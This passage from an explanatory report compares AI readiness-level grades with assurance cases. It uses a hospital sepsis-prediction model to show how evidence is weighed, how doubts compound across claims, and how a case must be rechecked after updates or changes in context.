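Short grades are useful because a busy official is more likely to notice that a system is at level 4 than to read a 200-page report. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force who helped develop the human readiness levels, says her group tried to match the technology readiness levels because generals and other Pentagon decision-makers already understood them.

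A system can be at level 4 on the RAIL scale for very different reasons. One project may be there because it has only worked in a laboratory. Another may work well in a hospital, but its developers may have no right to use the patient data. More testing would help only the first project, because the second project's problem is legal.

RAIL partly solves this by keeping the quoted passages, the caps and any objection from the final model. The five gates also preserve more information than a single level, since an official can see which gate a system failed. In both cases, the explanation is more useful than the grade, because someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know which claim is unsupported and what evidence would support it.

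### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case sets out that explanation directly. It starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. For the sepsis model, a hospital's main claim might be that the alerts help staff to treat sepsis sooner without overloading them. It could rest on five smaller claims:

1. The model's definition of sepsis matches the illness the hospital wants to catch.
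2. The score rises before clinicians act.
3. The model is accurate for this hospital's patients.
4. Staff have time to check the alerts.
5. The version in use is the one the hospital tested.

If the hospital switched to version 2 of the model, it would need new evidence for claims 1, 2, 3 and 5. Its evidence about staff time would still be relevant as long as the number of alerts stayed about the same. If the hospital opened a cancer ward instead, the model wouldn't change, but the hospital would need to recheck claim 3 because version 1 performed worse where cancer was more common. A scale whose grades change only when the software changes wouldn't show that claim 3 needs rechecking.

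Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, offer a way to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if *c* is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that hardly distinguishes a true claim from a false one, and negative for evidence against the claim.

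Suppose the claim is that the sepsis model warns doctors before they suspect sepsis, and the evidence is a high accuracy score from a test that includes predictions made after treatment began. A good early warning model might have a 90% chance of getting such a score, and a model that reacts to doctors' orders might have an 80% chance. The weight is (0.9 − 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.06, so the score is very weak evidence for this claim, however many patients the test covered. If the test counted only predictions made before treatment, the probabilities might be 80% and 10%, and a high score would have a weight of 0.78.

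The same reasoning applies to updates. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case in which engineers had thoroughly checked their method for judging test results, but for the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that check may be of no value unless the engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the method. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend calculating exact weights, because the probabilities are guesses. They think rough judgements such as "high" and "low" are usually enough to reveal weak evidence.

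An assurance case can also show how small doubts add up. If a hospital were 95% confident in each of the five claims about the sepsis model, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 77% confident that all five were true (0.95⁵). Grading the system by its weakest part would give 95%.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for DOD, where several of them work. Developers would plan for assurance, establish it and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. A system would keep its assured status only if this work continued, including new checks at regular intervals or after a significant event. The framework also brings together evidence from separate teams. A cybersecurity team might look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both might miss that a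 deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously.

The obvious drawback is the amount of work. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that traditional assurance is often expensive and slow, and that many developers think it holds back innovation. Kapusta and colleagues expect clearer requirements to speed up fielding, and would reuse safety and security records that programmes already have to produce. Someone still has to decide which claims each update affects. A small hospital may not have anyone who can do this, and would have to rely on the developer for everything except the local evidence.

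Assurance cases can also be biased, because the people who write them usually want the system to be approved and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Outside reviewers can correct this, but they often arrive late, when changes are expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching from the start for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and also suggest writing a case for the opposite conclusion. For the sepsis model, an obvious defeater would have been that the score rises because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

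An assurance case can still be wrong if nobody thinks of the right defeater, and there is little empirical evidence that such cases reduce accidents. But unlike a scale, an assurance case lets a reader see which claim has weak support and challenge it. Browne and Bailey suggest that DOD could require an "AI safety case" before it deploys any system with an AI component. An official could then use the readiness grades to decide which cases to examine first, and base the decision to deploy on the case itself.
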